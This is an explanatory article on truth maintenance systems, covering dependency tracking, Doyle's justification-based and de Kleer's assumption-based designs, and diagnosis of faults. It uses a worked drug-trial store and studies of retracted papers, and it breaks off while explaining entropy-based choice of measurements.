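# Truth maintenance systems and dependency tracking for retracting corrupted beliefs

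## What it takes to withdraw a belief and everything built on it

A truth maintenance system is a part of a computer program that records what each stored conclusion depends on. When someone withdraws a premise, the system uses these records to find and withdraw the conclusions that depended on it. Researchers usually trace the field to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, judged the thesis more important for the general idea of a separate module that manages beliefs for a larger problem-solving program than for any particular mechanism. Practical uses at that time included fault diagnosis. In 2026, several research groups applied the idea to the notes that AI agents keep between tasks.

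Shapiro (1998) points out in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* that no truth maintenance system can guarantee that its entries are true, and some researchers prefer the name "belief revision" for that reason. The system keeps a conclusion in force only while another entry in force supports it. Stores need this upkeep because their sources contradict one another or retract information, and because the world changes after someone has described it.

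### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a false entry removes only that entry. Any conclusions that people drew from it and recorded separately remain.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in medicine. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, they began with 1,330 retracted randomised trials and searched for the papers that cited them. They found 847 systematic reviews, which pool the results of trials on a question, that had used 312 of these trials in their calculations. The retracted trials had substantially distorted a result in 68 of the reviews, and 157 guideline documents drew on those 68. Most of the 847 reviews were never corrected. Retractions that came after a review was published explain only part of this, since 324 of the reviews appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted. *Artificial intelligence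 to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites another study, in which only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

Collections that language models write have the same weakness. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had a model build a knowledge graph, a network of linked statements, from 300 abstracts of cancer papers, 61 of them retracted. Choudhary then deleted the statements that came directly from the retracted papers, as current software does. The share of test searches that returned at least one item the model would not have produced from the remaining abstracts fell only from 32.2% to 28.0%. The affected items that remained were links that the software had inferred and summaries that the model had written, which need not mention a retracted paper.

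### The vocabulary of dependency

A *concept store* is a shared collection of written entries (facts, definitions, methods, conclusions) that many reasoners read and add to. A *premise* is an entry accepted without being derived from other entries, and an *assumption* is a premise marked as open to withdrawal. A *justification* records that one entry follows from specific other entries. A *dependency edge* links an entry to one of the entries in its justification. An entry can have several justifications, and any one of them can support it on its own.

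*Provenance* is a broader record of where an entry came from and what its author derived it from. *PROV-DM* (2013), the model for such records from the web standards body W3C, includes the people, institutions and activities involved in producing a thing. This helps a reader decide how far to trust an entry, but a list of everything involved does not show whether the entry still holds if one item is withdrawn, so the store also needs justifications.

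*Withdrawal* means marking an entry as no longer to be relied on, without necessarily deleting it. A withdrawn conclusion has lost its support in the store, but it may still be true.

### A small store, worked by hand

The following store has five premises and three conclusions about a drug D, a condition H and a clinical trial T. A trial is "adequately powered" when it is large enough to have a good chance of detecting the effect under study.

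| Entry | Content | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A trial is adequately powered if it has over 100 participants | premise |
| P2 | Trial T had 140 participants | premise |
| P3 | Trial T found that drug D lowers blood pressure | premise |
| P4 | An independent registry study found the same | premise |
| P5 | Lower blood pressure helps condition H | premise |
| C1 | T is adequately powered | P1 and P2 together |
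| C2 | D lowers blood pressure | C1 and P3 together; separately, P4 alone |
| C3 | A guideline recommends D for H | C2 and P5 together |

Suppose a statistician rightly objects to P1 because the number of participants a trial needs depends on how large an effect it looks for and how much the measurements vary, so no fixed number works for every trial. The store withdraws P1. C1's only justification needed P1, so C1 is withdrawn too. C2 loses the justification that ran through C1 but keeps the one that runs through P4, so it stays. C3 also stays, because it rests on C2 and P5, which both remain. P3 stays because it reports what T found, and the objection is about how much that finding can support.

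Suppose the store also withdraws P4 because the registry study mixed up its patient records. C2 now has no justification left, so it goes out, and so does C3, which depends on it. All three conclusions are now out, while P2, P3 and P5 remain. If the store had withdrawn only P4, no other belief would have changed, because the trial would still have supported C2.

In *A Model for Belief Revision*, Martins and Shapiro (1988) state the standard for these results, which is that after a withdrawal, the store should hold what it would have held if it had started without the withdrawn premise. Starting from P2 to P5, the system would have derived C2 from P4, then C3, but never C1. If P4 is also withdrawn, nothing follows from the remaining premises.

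A store can miss this standard by withdrawing too little, as in the graph that Choudhary cleaned, or by withdrawing an entry that was still sound, which is *over-withdrawal*. Taking out C2 and C3 along with P1 would be over-withdrawal, and patients would lose a recommendation that still had supporting evidence.

The medical data suggest that a blanket rule would make this mistake often. When Xu and colleagues removed the retracted trials and recalculated the pooled results, 8.4% changed direction and 16.0% gained or lost statistical significance. About four in five did neither. Results pooled from fewer trials were more likely to change, as one would expect when less other support remains. In 5.0% of the calculations, every trial had been retracted, as with C2 once P1 and P4 are both gone. One of these calculations tested whether droperidol, an anti-nausea drug, caused dizziness compared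 with placebo, and all eight of its trials had been retracted.

The comparison with the example store is imperfect because each trial in a pooled calculation adds some weight, while a justification either holds or fails. Xu and colleagues found that 15.7% of the results they recalculated changed in size by more than half, and a record of justifications alone would not show such a change.

### Readers who see a few entries at a time

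A person who had the whole example store on one page could do all of this by eye. It gets harder when the store is large and each reader sees only a small part of it. *Factored cognition* deliberately divides work this way. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, describes it as breaking a hard problem into many small, mostly independent tasks, done by people or programs who do not know the big picture. In its thought experiment, a person with 15 minutes to answer a question can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each and can delegate in turn.

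Suppose a reader in such a group must decide whether a patient with H should receive D. The reader searches the store and finds C3, C2 and P5. These entries agree with one another, and each was sound when its author wrote it. P1 and P4 are further back in the chain of reasoning, and the question gives the reader no reason to look for them. If someone has withdrawn both premises and done nothing more, the reader will recommend the drug on no evidence.

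More careful reading would not help, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*. Suppose two copies of the store differ only in whether a distant premise has failed. If the search returns the same entries from both, and none of them concerns that premise, the reader has the same evidence in both cases and will make the same decision, which will be wrong in one of them. The reader can avoid this error only by checking the conclusion afresh, which is the work the store was supposed to save. Wang and colleagues add that showing the reader more entries only moves the problem to longer chains and busier stores. Something outside the reader's view has to change what the reader sees, for instance by marking C3 as withdrawn before the search returns it.

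### Four recurring tasks

To withdraw a belief and everything built on it, a store must record dependencies, find the faulty premise, withdraw the beliefs that depend on it, and rebuild what can be saved.

**Recording dependencies.** Someone or something has to record the justification for each belief. Martins and Shapiro observe that in the early systems of Doyle and de Kleer, inference happened outside the truth maintenance system, which passively stored whatever support it received. Their own program worked out the dependencies from the rules of logic it applied. This works only where the reasoning follows formal rules. An entry in ordinary prose isn't derived by such rules, so its justification is a claim by its author, who can be mistaken.

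One easy mistake is to list everything the reader consulted as part of a claim's justification. W3C distinguishes using a thing from deriving something from it, and gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never applies it, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a reader who had P5 in view while writing C2 but did not rely on it should leave P5 out of the justification. Otherwise, a later doubt about condition H will cause a sound claim about blood pressure to be withdrawn. If the reader instead forgets an edge, a conclusion will be kept after its support has been withdrawn.

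The store also needs to record which supports are sufficient together or alone. If it listed C1, P3 and P4 under C2 without recording that P4 suffices alone, withdrawing P1 would seem to undermine C2. Choudhary tested a policy that ignored this grouping and deleted every item with any link to a withdrawn source. It removed all the contamination from his test searches and lost at most 1.6 percentage points of the results that a perfect cleanup would have returned. That loss is small, but the store was only a few layers deep, and over-withdrawal should lose more where each entry supports long chains of conclusions.

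**Finding the faulty premise.** Sometimes a retraction notice identifies the faulty premise, but more often the first sign of trouble is a contradiction several inferences later. An older method was to undo the most recent additions one at a time, relevant or not, until the contradiction went away. Dependency records allow a more direct search. McAllester describes tracing the contradictory entry back to its supports, then to their supports, until only premises remain.

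Suppose a later and larger trial finds that D does not lower blood pressure, which contradicts C2. Tracing back from C2 shows that P1, P2, P3 and P4 are suspects and P5 is not. It also shows that C2 has two justifications, so withdrawing one suspect may not be enough. Either P4 and at least one of P1, P2 and P3 must be withdrawn, or the new trial is wrong.

The records do not determine which suspect to remove. Shapiro calls this choice much less clear than the search for suspects, and the program he built with Martins showed the user the whole list. He takes one principle from related work in logic, which is to give up as little information as possible by removing the suspect with the fewest dependents. He knew of no working system that did so. If applied to every entry behind the contradiction, the principle would remove the new trial, because nothing depends on it yet. It would regularly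 discard corrections to old, heavily used entries for the same reason, so the number of dependents is a poor guide to which entry is false.

Once a premise is selected for withdrawal, the system has to find every entry that depends on it and check whether each has other support. Doyle's system does this by following stored justifications, and de Kleer's by keeping with each entry a list of the assumption sets that would support it. In both designs the withdrawal has to begin at a premise, because if someone removes C1 but keeps P1 and P2, the next reader of those two premises can derive C1 again.

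Marking an entry has two advantages over erasing it. Martins and Shapiro note that a marked entry can be restored without repeating the work if its premise is later accepted again. The old entry may also remain correct as history. *TRACE* (2026), which deals with memory shared among several AI agents, gives the example of a traveller who changes destination. A recommendation tied to the old destination no longer applies, but it may have been right when the agent made it. Similarly, nobody should prescribe based on C3 after the withdrawal, but a doctor reviewing past prescriptions would need to know that the guideline once recommended D.

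When P1 is withdrawn, C2 stays because the store already holds a second justification for it. C1 stays out until someone does a proper calculation from T's 140 participants, the effect it was designed to detect and the spread of its measurements. T may well have been large enough, and the calculation could show that. If C2's text gave the size of the effect as T measured it, someone also has to rewrite that text from the registry study.

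*MemShift* (2026), a study of memories that language models derive about their users, separates detecting an out-of-date entry from repairing it. It points to software that recompiles a program after a change. Such software benefits greatly from knowing which parts are out of date, because rebuilding a part from the same inputs always gives the same result. A language model, by contrast, may produce two different entries if it rewrites C2 twice from the same registry study.

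## Doyle's justification-based system

Truth maintenance grew out of a program for analysing electronic circuits, which Richard Stallman and Gerald Jay Sussman wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1970s. A transistor obeys a different set of simple equations when it is off, amplifying or fully on, and the right set depends on voltages that the engineer has not yet calculated. Engineers therefore assume a state for each transistor, calculate the resulting voltages, and revise an assumption if the results contradict it.

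The hard part is deciding which assumption to revise. The older method, chronological backtracking, undoes the most recent guess first. Suppose a program is guessing the states of ten transistors in a circuit, each with three possible states. Its first two guesses cannot both be right, but it finds the contradiction only after guessing all ten. Chronological backtracking would try all 6,561 combinations of states for the other eight transistors before changing either of the first two guesses.

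*Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes a program that attached a justification to every fact it deduced, listing the earlier facts and the rule it had used. When the program reached a contradiction, it used these justifications to limit its search to the guesses that had contributed to the contradiction. Users could also read the justifications to see how the rules had produced a result.

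Doyle (1976), in *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning*, explains why Stallman and Sussman's system, ARS, kept every derivation it found for each fact. Other programs recorded only one, so backtracking could leave facts supporting one another in a circle. Whenever a fact lost its support, ARS searched the whole database for non-circular support for each fact, a process Stallman and Sussman called "fact garbage collection". Doyle saw that most of this work was unnecessary, because only facts whose support ran through the lost one could be affected. He proposed a general system that would check only those facts.

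### A separate module for reasons

Doyle developed the proposal into a working system between 1977 and 1979. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) describes many programs of the time as having pieces of deductions scattered through their code. Doyle collected these pieces in one module, the truth maintenance system. The rest of the program, the problem solver, does the reasoning. It passes each conclusion and the reasons for it to the module, which works out what the program should currently believe.

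*An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) lists three services that a truth maintenance system provides. It stores every inference, so that the problem solver never has to repeat one. It lets the problem solver draw conclusions from a lack of evidence to the contrary. It also keeps the current beliefs free of known contradictions.

The module uses only the links between entries, not their wording, so the same code can serve circuit analysis or medicine. It cannot detect that "D lowers blood pressure" conflicts with "D does not lower blood pressure" unless the problem solver reports the conflict. It also cannot tell a good inference from a bad one. Doyle (1983) called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name than "truth maintenance". Some philosophers and logicians doubt that a reasoner needs to keep its reasons, a view Doyle (1992) discussed at length in *Reason Maintenance and Belief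 Revision*.

### Nodes, labels and justifications

The system gives each entry a *node* and labels the node *in* if at least one of its justifications is valid and *out* if none is.

A node can be out without being false. Doyle's 1976 proposal allows each fact to have a negative, a node with its own label. If "D lowers blood pressure" is in and its negative is out, the program believes that the drug works. If the labels are reversed, it believes that the drug does not work. If both are out, it believes neither, and if both are in, there is a contradiction. After P1 and P4 are withdrawn in the example store, C2 and its negative are both out.

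A justification has two lists of nodes, an *in-list* and an *out-list*. It is valid when every node on the in-list is in and every node on the out-list is out. In the example store, all the out-lists are empty so far. C2 has two justifications, a trial justification with C1 and P3 on its in-list and a registry justification with only P4. A premise has a justification with both lists empty, which is always valid. The system withdraws the premise by removing that justification.

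When a node has several valid justifications, the system picks one as its current support. This must be *well-founded support*, meaning support that traces back to premises without circularity. More exactly, there must be an ordering of the in nodes in which each node comes after everything on the in-list of its current support.

Keeping one current support for each in node saves work, because the node stays in as long as none of the nodes in that support changes label, whatever happens to its other justifications. This doesn't work for an out node, because any of its justifications might become valid and bring it in.

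### Withdrawing a premise, step by step

While all the out-lists are empty, withdrawal takes four steps:

1. Remove the premise's justification.
2. Take the label off the premise and off every node whose current support runs through it, directly or through other nodes.
3. Look for an unlabelled node with a justification whose in-list nodes are all in. Label it in, make that justification its current support, and repeat until there are no more such nodes.
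4. Label everything that remains out.

Suppose the trial came before the registry study, so that C2's current support is the trial justification. The store now withdraws P1.

| Node | Before | Loses its label in step 2? | After | Current support afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | in | yes | out | none |
| P2, P3, P4, P5 | in | no | in | premises |
| C1 | in | yes | out | none |
| C2 | in | yes | in | P4 |
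| C3 | in | yes | in | C2 and P5 |

C1, C2 and C3 all lose their labels because their support traces back to P1. In step 3, the system finds that C2's registry justification is valid, since P4 kept its label. It labels C2 "in", which makes C3's justification valid too. C1 has no valid justification left, so the system labels it "out" in step 4.

If the registry justification had been C2's current support from the start, the system would have unlabelled only P1 and C1, and C2 and C3 would have kept their labels throughout. The final result is the same, so the choice of current support affects how much work a withdrawal takes but not which entries survive.

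If the store also withdraws P4, then C2 and C3 lose their labels again. This time neither has a valid justification at step 3, so both are labeled out.

To carry out these steps efficiently, the program can keep a count, for each justification, of the in-list nodes that have not yet come in. Whenever a node comes in, the program lowers the count of each justification that lists it, and when a count reaches zero, that justification is valid. The program needs to process each dependency edge only once, so the time for relabelling grows in proportion to the number of edges among the affected nodes.

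### Two conclusions that hold each other up

Suppose someone who has read only the guideline adds another justification to the original store. It gives C3, the recommendation of D for condition H, as a reason for C2, the claim that D lowers blood pressure, because the committee probably wouldn't have recommended the drug if it did not work. But the committee's reason for recommending it was C2, so C2 and C3 now support each other.

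The circle is harmless while the trial or the registry study supports C2 from outside, but it can cause an error when the store withdraws P1 and P4. A simple program might check the entries one at a time and keep any that still has a valid justification. It would remove C1, whose only justification needs P1. It would keep C2 because, although the trial and registry justifications have failed, the guideline justification is still valid while C3 is in. It would then keep C3 because C2 and P5 are both in. The store would still recommend the drug after losing all its evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure, and repeating the check would not change the result.

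Doyle's procedure avoids this by removing the labels from both C2 and C3 before looking for new support for either. C2 cannot be labeled in through the guideline justification because C3 has no label yet, and C3 cannot be labeled in because it needs C2. Step 3 therefore ends without restoring either, and step 4 labels both out.

Programmers face the same problem when they reclaim memory, which is presumably where the name "fact garbage collection" comes from. If a program frees a piece of memory only when nothing else points to it, two abandoned pieces that point to each other will never be freed. The usual remedy is to start from the memory the program is definitely using, follow the pointers from there, and free whatever they do not reach. Step 3 does the same with beliefs, starting from the premises.

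The store can contain circular justifications and still require well-founded support. Doyle notes that circles arise naturally from equivalences, where each of two statements implies the other and either may gain evidence first. If a new study showed directly that D helps patients with H, C3 would have support of its own, and C2 could then come back in through the guideline justification. The people who write the entries decide whether a recommendation is a good enough reason to believe a claim about blood pressure. The system only prevents C2 from counting as evidence for itself.

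### Conclusions from a lack of evidence

Out-lists allow an entry to depend on the absence of another entry. Doyle (1977) presents this in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* as a way to represent assumptions consistently. In the example store, P3 is the finding of trial T. Instead of accepting it unconditionally, the store could give it a justification with an empty in-list and the node "The journal has retracted T" on the out-list. P3 would then be in by default. If someone later recorded a retraction, that node would come in, P3's justification would fail, and relabelling would update P3 and the entries that depend on it. If the journal then announced that it had retracted the wrong paper, the retraction node would go out and P3 would return without being re-entered.

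The 1976 proposal generalizes this with an operator called PRESUMABLY, which makes the program believe a fact as long as the fact's negative is out. Doyle also shows how to rank alternatives. The first choice is in unless its negative is in, and each later choice is in only if the negatives of all the earlier ones are in and its own is out. A circuit program could use this ranking to assume that a transistor is amplifying, assume it is off if something rules out amplifying, and assume it is fully on only after ruling out both.

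Doyle originally wanted out-lists mainly for controlling what a program works on. His example begins with the facts that Socrates is Greek and that Socrates and Turing are human, and the rule that humans are fallible. When someone asks whether there are any fallible Greeks, the program creates a goal to find one. The goal is justified as long as the question is in and there is no answer yet. It leads to subgoals, such as finding something human. Once the program has derived that Socrates is both fallible and Greek, the goal's justification fails, and the goal and its subgoals go out. The conclusions that Socrates and Turing are fallible stay in because they rest on the facts and the rule about humans, not on the goal that led the program to derive them.

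### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

Doyle's form of dependency-directed backtracking also relies on out-lists. In this example, the store is in its original state, before any withdrawals and without the circular justification. C2's current support is the registry study, and each premise is an assumption that the store holds by default. P4, for example, is in as long as the node "P4 is unreliable" is out. The larger trial then contradicts C2. The store records the trial's finding as P6, also held by default, and derives C4, "D does not lower blood pressure", from it.

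The problem solver reports that C2 and C4 contradict each other. The system traces the current support of each back to its assumptions, which are P4 for C2 and P6 for C4. It then creates a node to record that P4 and P6 cannot both hold. A set of assumptions known to lead to a contradiction is called a *nogood*. The system picks one of the two assumptions to give up, say P4, and adds a justification for "P4 is unreliable" with the nogood and P6 on the in-list. That node becomes in, P4 becomes out, and the system begins relabelling.

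C2 immediately comes back in, this time through the trial justification, and the contradiction returns with it. The system traces the support again and finds P1, P2, P3 and P6. It records them as a second nogood and retracts one, say P3. C2 then has no support left, so both C2 and C3 go out. The search takes two rounds because it follows only current support and therefore finds one line of argument at a time.

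Because the system records why each assumption went out, it can reverse the decision. Suppose the larger trial turns out to be fraudulent and the store withdraws P6. The justifications for "P4 is unreliable" and "P3 is unreliable" both list P6, so both nodes go out. P4 and P3 come back in, followed by C2 and C3. If the system had deleted P4 and P3 instead, someone would have had to remember that the fraudulent trial was the only evidence against them.

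The nogood has to outlast the contradiction that produced it. With an ordinary justification, it would lose its support as soon as P4 went out. Doyle therefore added a *conditional proof*, a justification that is valid if one belief would follow from certain others, whether or not the program currently holds them. "P4 and P6 together lead to a contradiction" remains true after the program has given up P4. In the circuit with ten transistors, a nogood containing the guesses for the first two transistors permanently rules out 6,561 of the 59,049 possible combinations.

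### Loops with no valid labelling, or several

In ARS, a new fact could remove an old one only by exposing a contradiction. With out-lists, a new entry can also invalidate a justification that depended on its absence, so the system must be able to withdraw beliefs after additions as well as removals. Logicians call such reasoning *non-monotonic* because the set of conclusions can shrink as the set of premises grows.

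Loops that pass through an out-list cause more serious trouble. Suppose one guideline committee recommends drug D unless there is a recommendation for drug E, and another recommends E unless there is one for D. There are two valid labellings, one with only D in and one with only E in, and the store contains no reason to prefer either. The labelling a reader sees may depend on the order in which the program checked the nodes.

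With three committees in a ring, there may be no valid labelling. Suppose the first recommends D unless E is recommended, the second recommends E unless F is recommended, and the third recommends F unless D is recommended. If D is in, then F is out, so E is in, so D must be out. If D is out, then F is in, so E is out, so D must be in.

Doyle knew in 1976 that such structures were possible and that the general problem of finding a valid labelling is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed labelling quickly, but every known method for finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case. He was not worried, because he had been unable to construct a natural example with no valid labelling, and none of the circles he had met in practice contained out-lists. That was reasonable for a program whose rules came from one or two people. The risk is greater in a store with many authors, because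 each can write a sensible rule without seeing the whole ring, as the three committees did.

Charles Elkan put the problem on a firmer footing in 1990. As Ben-Eliyahu (1996), in *A Hierarchy of Tractable Subsets for Computing Stable Models*, explains, he showed that finding a valid labelling for Doyle's system is exactly the same task as finding a "stable model" of a logic program, which other researchers had studied separately and which is intractable in general. The definition of a stable model also provides a simple test for any proposed labelling:

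1. Delete every justification that has an in node on its out-list.
2. Empty the out-lists of the justifications that remain.
3. Starting with every node out, bring in whatever the remaining justifications support.
4. Accept the proposal if the result matches it.

In the example of the two committees, suppose the proposal is that D is in and E is out. The test deletes E's justification, because D is on its out-list, and leaves D's justification with no conditions. D then comes in and E does not, as proposed, so the proposal passes. A proposal that both drugs are in fails, because the test deletes both justifications and neither drug comes in. A proposal that both are out also fails, because both justifications remain and both drugs come in.

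The problem is difficult because a program may have to test many proposed labellings. Ben-Eliyahu shows that if *k* different nodes appear on out-lists, there are at most 2<sup>k</sup> valid labellings, and a program can find them all by trying each combination of labels for those *k* nodes. Three such nodes have 8 combinations, and 40 have about 1.1 trillion.

Most uses of defaults can avoid this limit. If no loop passes through an out-list, there is exactly one valid labelling, and a program can find it in time proportional to the size of the store, as it could without out-lists. The rule that P3 stands unless the journal has retracted T meets this condition, as long as the record of the retraction does not depend on P3. Programs can also find all the loops in a store in linear time, so a store could check each new justification on arrival and refuse any that would close a loop through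 an out-list. The third committee would then learn of the ring when it tried to add its rule, and could discuss with the other two which drug should come first.

Ben-Eliyahu also sorts stores that cannot avoid such loops into classes by how far they are from being loop-free. A store in class *k* has at most *k* valid labellings, and a program can work out the class quickly before starting the search. For a shared store, this makes it possible to predict which parts will take a lot of computation to keep up to date.

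### One set of beliefs at a time

Forbus and de Kleer (1993), in *Building Problem Solvers*, call designs of this kind "justification-based truth maintenance systems". Each node has a single label, so the system represents a single set of beliefs. This suits finding one good answer, such as the voltages in a circuit, but is less convenient for comparing several answers.

Suppose a reviewer wants to compare what the example store would support if the larger trial is right with what it would support if the trial is wrong. The system has to put P6 in, relabel, and show the results, then take P6 out and do the same again. The problem solver does not have to repeat any inferences, because the justifications stay on file. Doyle also points out that anything the program derives while exploring a hypothesis survives if it does not depend on that hypothesis. But at every switch, the system has to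 relabel every entry whose support is affected. Three disputed premises already give eight combinations to compare, and ten give 1,024.

Contradictions are awkward for the same reason. When C2 and C4 conflict, the system removes the conflict at once by giving up an assumption on one side. Researchers may prefer to keep both results for a year while they wait for another trial, and work out what would follow from each. Two readers who disagree about the registry study also cannot each have their own labels, because P4 must be in or out for everyone. De Kleer's assumption-based system removes the need to switch between sets of assumptions by recording the sets under which each entry would hold.

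## De Kleer's assumption-based system

Johan de Kleer worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center on programs that predict how devices behave and find faults in electronic circuits. These programs must compare explanations that contradict one another, which is awkward in a system with a single set of beliefs. In *An Assumption-Based TMS*, he writes that he developed his alternative out of frustration with the existing packages.

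De Kleer kept Doyle's nodes and justifications, but his system stores with each entry the smallest sets of assumptions from which the entry follows, rather than "in" or "out". These sets stay the same when someone withdraws an assumption. To find out whether an entry survives, the system only has to check whether at least one of its sets is still intact.

### Environments, labels and contexts

An *environment* is a set of assumptions. An entry *holds* in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications. An environment is a *nogood* if a contradiction follows from it; otherwise it is consistent. A *context* is a consistent environment together with everything that follows from it, which is what someone who accepts exactly those assumptions should believe. An entry's *label* is the list of minimal consistent environments in which it holds.

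Suppose all five premises of the example store are assumptions. Each one's label contains a single environment, with only itself in it. The conclusions have these labels:

| Entry | Label | Without P1 | Without P1 and P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | {P1, P2} | fails | fails |
| C2 | {P1, P2, P3} and {P4} | holds, through {P4} | fails |
| C3 | {P1, P2, P3, P5} and {P4, P5} | holds, through {P4, P5} | fails |

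The system fills in the last two columns by checking whether the assumptions still in force include every member of some environment in the label. The results match those of Doyle's procedure, but no label has changed, so the system has nothing to restore if the statistician withdraws the objection to P1. Two readers who disagree about the registry study can use the same store at the same time, one assuming P4 and the other leaving it out.

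Labels also help a reader who sees only a few entries. C3's label names P1 and P4, although both are several steps back in the reasoning, so a reader with C3 and a list of withdrawn assumptions can check the recommendation without opening any other entry. The label also shows that C3 cannot hold without P5, which is in both of its environments. Withdrawing any other single assumption would leave one environment intact.

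If the store accepted P2 unconditionally, P2's label would contain the empty environment, meaning that P2 holds under any assumptions. C1's label would then shrink to {P1}. A label with no environments, by contrast, means that the entry does not follow from any consistent set of assumptions.

### What makes a label correct

De Kleer requires four properties of every label:

- It is *sound* if the entry follows from each environment in it.
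- It is *consistent* if no contradiction follows from any of its environments.
- It is *complete* if every consistent environment in which the entry holds includes one of those in the label.
- It is *minimal* if no environment in it includes another.

Errors in soundness and completeness have opposite effects on withdrawal. If C2's label contained {P3} alone, it would be unsound, and C2 would stay in use after both P1 and P4 were withdrawn. If the label lacked {P4}, it would be incomplete, and withdrawing P1 would unnecessarily remove C2 and the recommendation. Adding {P4, P5} to the label would break minimality, which would never produce a wrong answer but would waste space and suggest that C2 is related to condition H.

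Even a label with all four properties reflects only the recorded justifications, so an unrecorded dependency does the same harm here as in Doyle's system.

### Computing the labels

The system updates labels whenever the problem solver adds a justification. Forbus and de Kleer describe the procedure:

1. Take one environment from the label of each entry on which the justification relies, and merge them. Do this for every possible combination.
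2. Add the results to the label of the entry that the justification supports. Delete every nogood and every environment that includes another in the label.
3. If the label has not changed, stop.
4. If the supported entry is a contradiction, record the new environments as nogoods, and delete them and all sets that include them from every label.
5. Otherwise, repeat the procedure for each justification that relies on the changed entry.

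In the example store, C1 relies on P1 and P2, whose labels have one environment each, so there is one combination, {P1, P2}. C2's trial justification merges {P1, P2} with {P3} to give {P1, P2, P3}, and its registry justification adds a second environment, {P4}. C3 relies on C2, which has two environments, and P5, which has one, so there are two combinations, {P1, P2, P3, P5} and {P4, P5}.

The procedure always ends, because a finite number of assumptions can form only a finite number of environments. The order in which justifications arrive does not affect the final labels. This is useful when many authors add entries at different times.

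The procedure also handles circular support without a special check. Suppose someone again adds C3 as a reason for C2. Step 1 produces the environments {P1, P2, P3, P5} and {P4, P5} for C2. Step 2 deletes both because they include {P1, P2, P3} and {P4}, which are already in C2's label. The label is unchanged, so the procedure stops. This works for any loop, because an environment passed around it can only gain assumptions and so always returns as a superset of the original.

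The same justification can still pass on new evidence. If a new study, P7, showed directly that D helps patients with H, C3's label would gain {P7}. The procedure would then add {P7} to C2's label, which contains no subset of {P7}. Passing {P7} from C2 back to C3 would produce {P5, P7}, which step 2 would delete because it includes {P7}, already in C3's label.

### Withdrawing an inference

An inference can be faulty even when its premises are sound. The guideline committee might have inferred C3 from C2 and P5 without considering D's side effects. To allow an inference to be withdrawn, the problem solver adds an assumption to its justification, such as J, "this inference is sound". C3's environments become {P1, P2, P3, P5, J} and {P4, P5, J}, and withdrawing J removes the support for C3 without affecting C2 or P5.

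*An Assumption-Based TMS* describes this as the only reasonable way to retract a justification. Without J, the system would have to delete the justification and recompute every label downstream. If the deleted justification had helped produce a nogood, the system might also have to remove the nogood and restore the environments it had ruled out, which could affect every label in the store.

In a store of ordinary prose, every justification might need an assumption like J. These assumptions lengthen the labels. They can also add environments, because two derivations from the same premises then need separate environments instead of sharing one.

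### Contradictions that can wait

The larger trial, P6, led to C4, "D does not lower blood pressure", which contradicts C2. C4's label is {P6}. Combining it with each of C2's two environments gives the contradiction's environments, {P1, P2, P3, P6} and {P4, P6}, which the system records as nogoods. Doyle's backtracking needed two rounds to find the same two sets.

The labels of C2 and C4 do not change, because neither contains a nogood. Both results can therefore stay in the store while researchers resolve the conflict. A conclusion that relied on both C2 and C4 would have an empty label.

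A reader has to choose a consistent set of assumptions before asking what holds, because in this system nothing holds in an inconsistent environment. A reader who accepts all six assumptions gets no conclusions until they give up at least one.

### Finding the faulty assumption

De Kleer's earlier work on circuits involved the same choice. A program that looks for a fault assumes that every component works, predicts what the circuit should do, and compares the prediction with measurements. If the two differ, at least one assumption is false.

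De Kleer and Williams built the General Diagnostic Engine on top of the assumption-based system and described it in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987). The program needs a description of how each component behaves when it works, but not of how it can fail. Their example is a circuit with three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2). The inputs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3.

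| Component | Computes | Expected value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | X = A × C | 6 | not yet measured |
| M2 | Y = B × D | 6 | not yet measured |
| M3 | Z = C × E | 6 | not yet measured |
| A1 | F = X + Y | 12 | 10 |
| A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 | 12 |

The prediction that F is 12 depends on M1, M2 and A1 all working. Since F is 10, at least one of them is faulty. De Kleer and Williams call such a set of components a *conflict*. It is a nogood whose assumptions are that the components work.

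The correct value of G produces another conflict. If M1 and A1 work, then X is 6, and Y must be 4 to make F equal 10. If M3 and A2 also work, then Z is 6 and G should be 10. But G is 12, so at least one of A1, A2, M1 and M3 is faulty, whether or not M2 works.

A *diagnosis* is a set of components whose failure would explain all the measurements. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) gives the general rule that a minimal diagnosis is a minimal *hitting set* of the minimal conflicts. A hitting set shares at least one member with every conflict, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some conflict with no member in the set.

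The program builds the diagnoses one conflict at a time. The conflict {A1, M1, M2} leaves three possibilities, each with one faulty component. A1 and M1 are also in the other conflict, {A1, A2, M1, M3}, so either could explain everything alone. M2 is not. If only M2 were faulty, Y would be 4 and G would be 10. The program therefore pairs M2 with each member of that conflict, and drops the pairs that contain A1 or M1 because those components are sufficient alone. Four minimal diagnoses remain:

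- A1 is faulty.
- M1 is faulty.
- M2 and A2 are both faulty. M2 gives 4 instead of 6, and A2 then adds 4 and 6 to get 12.
- M2 and M3 are both faulty. M2 gives 4 and M3 gives 8, so G is 12 although A2 works.

Before any measurements, there were 32 possible combinations of working and faulty components. The measurements have ruled out only five, but these four minimal diagnoses describe the other 27, because each of the 27 includes at least one of the four.

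### Choosing what to check next

To narrow the list, the program chooses the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, −∑ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where each *p* is the probability of a candidate diagnosis. Entropy is 0 when one candidate is certain and 1 when there are two equally likely candidates.

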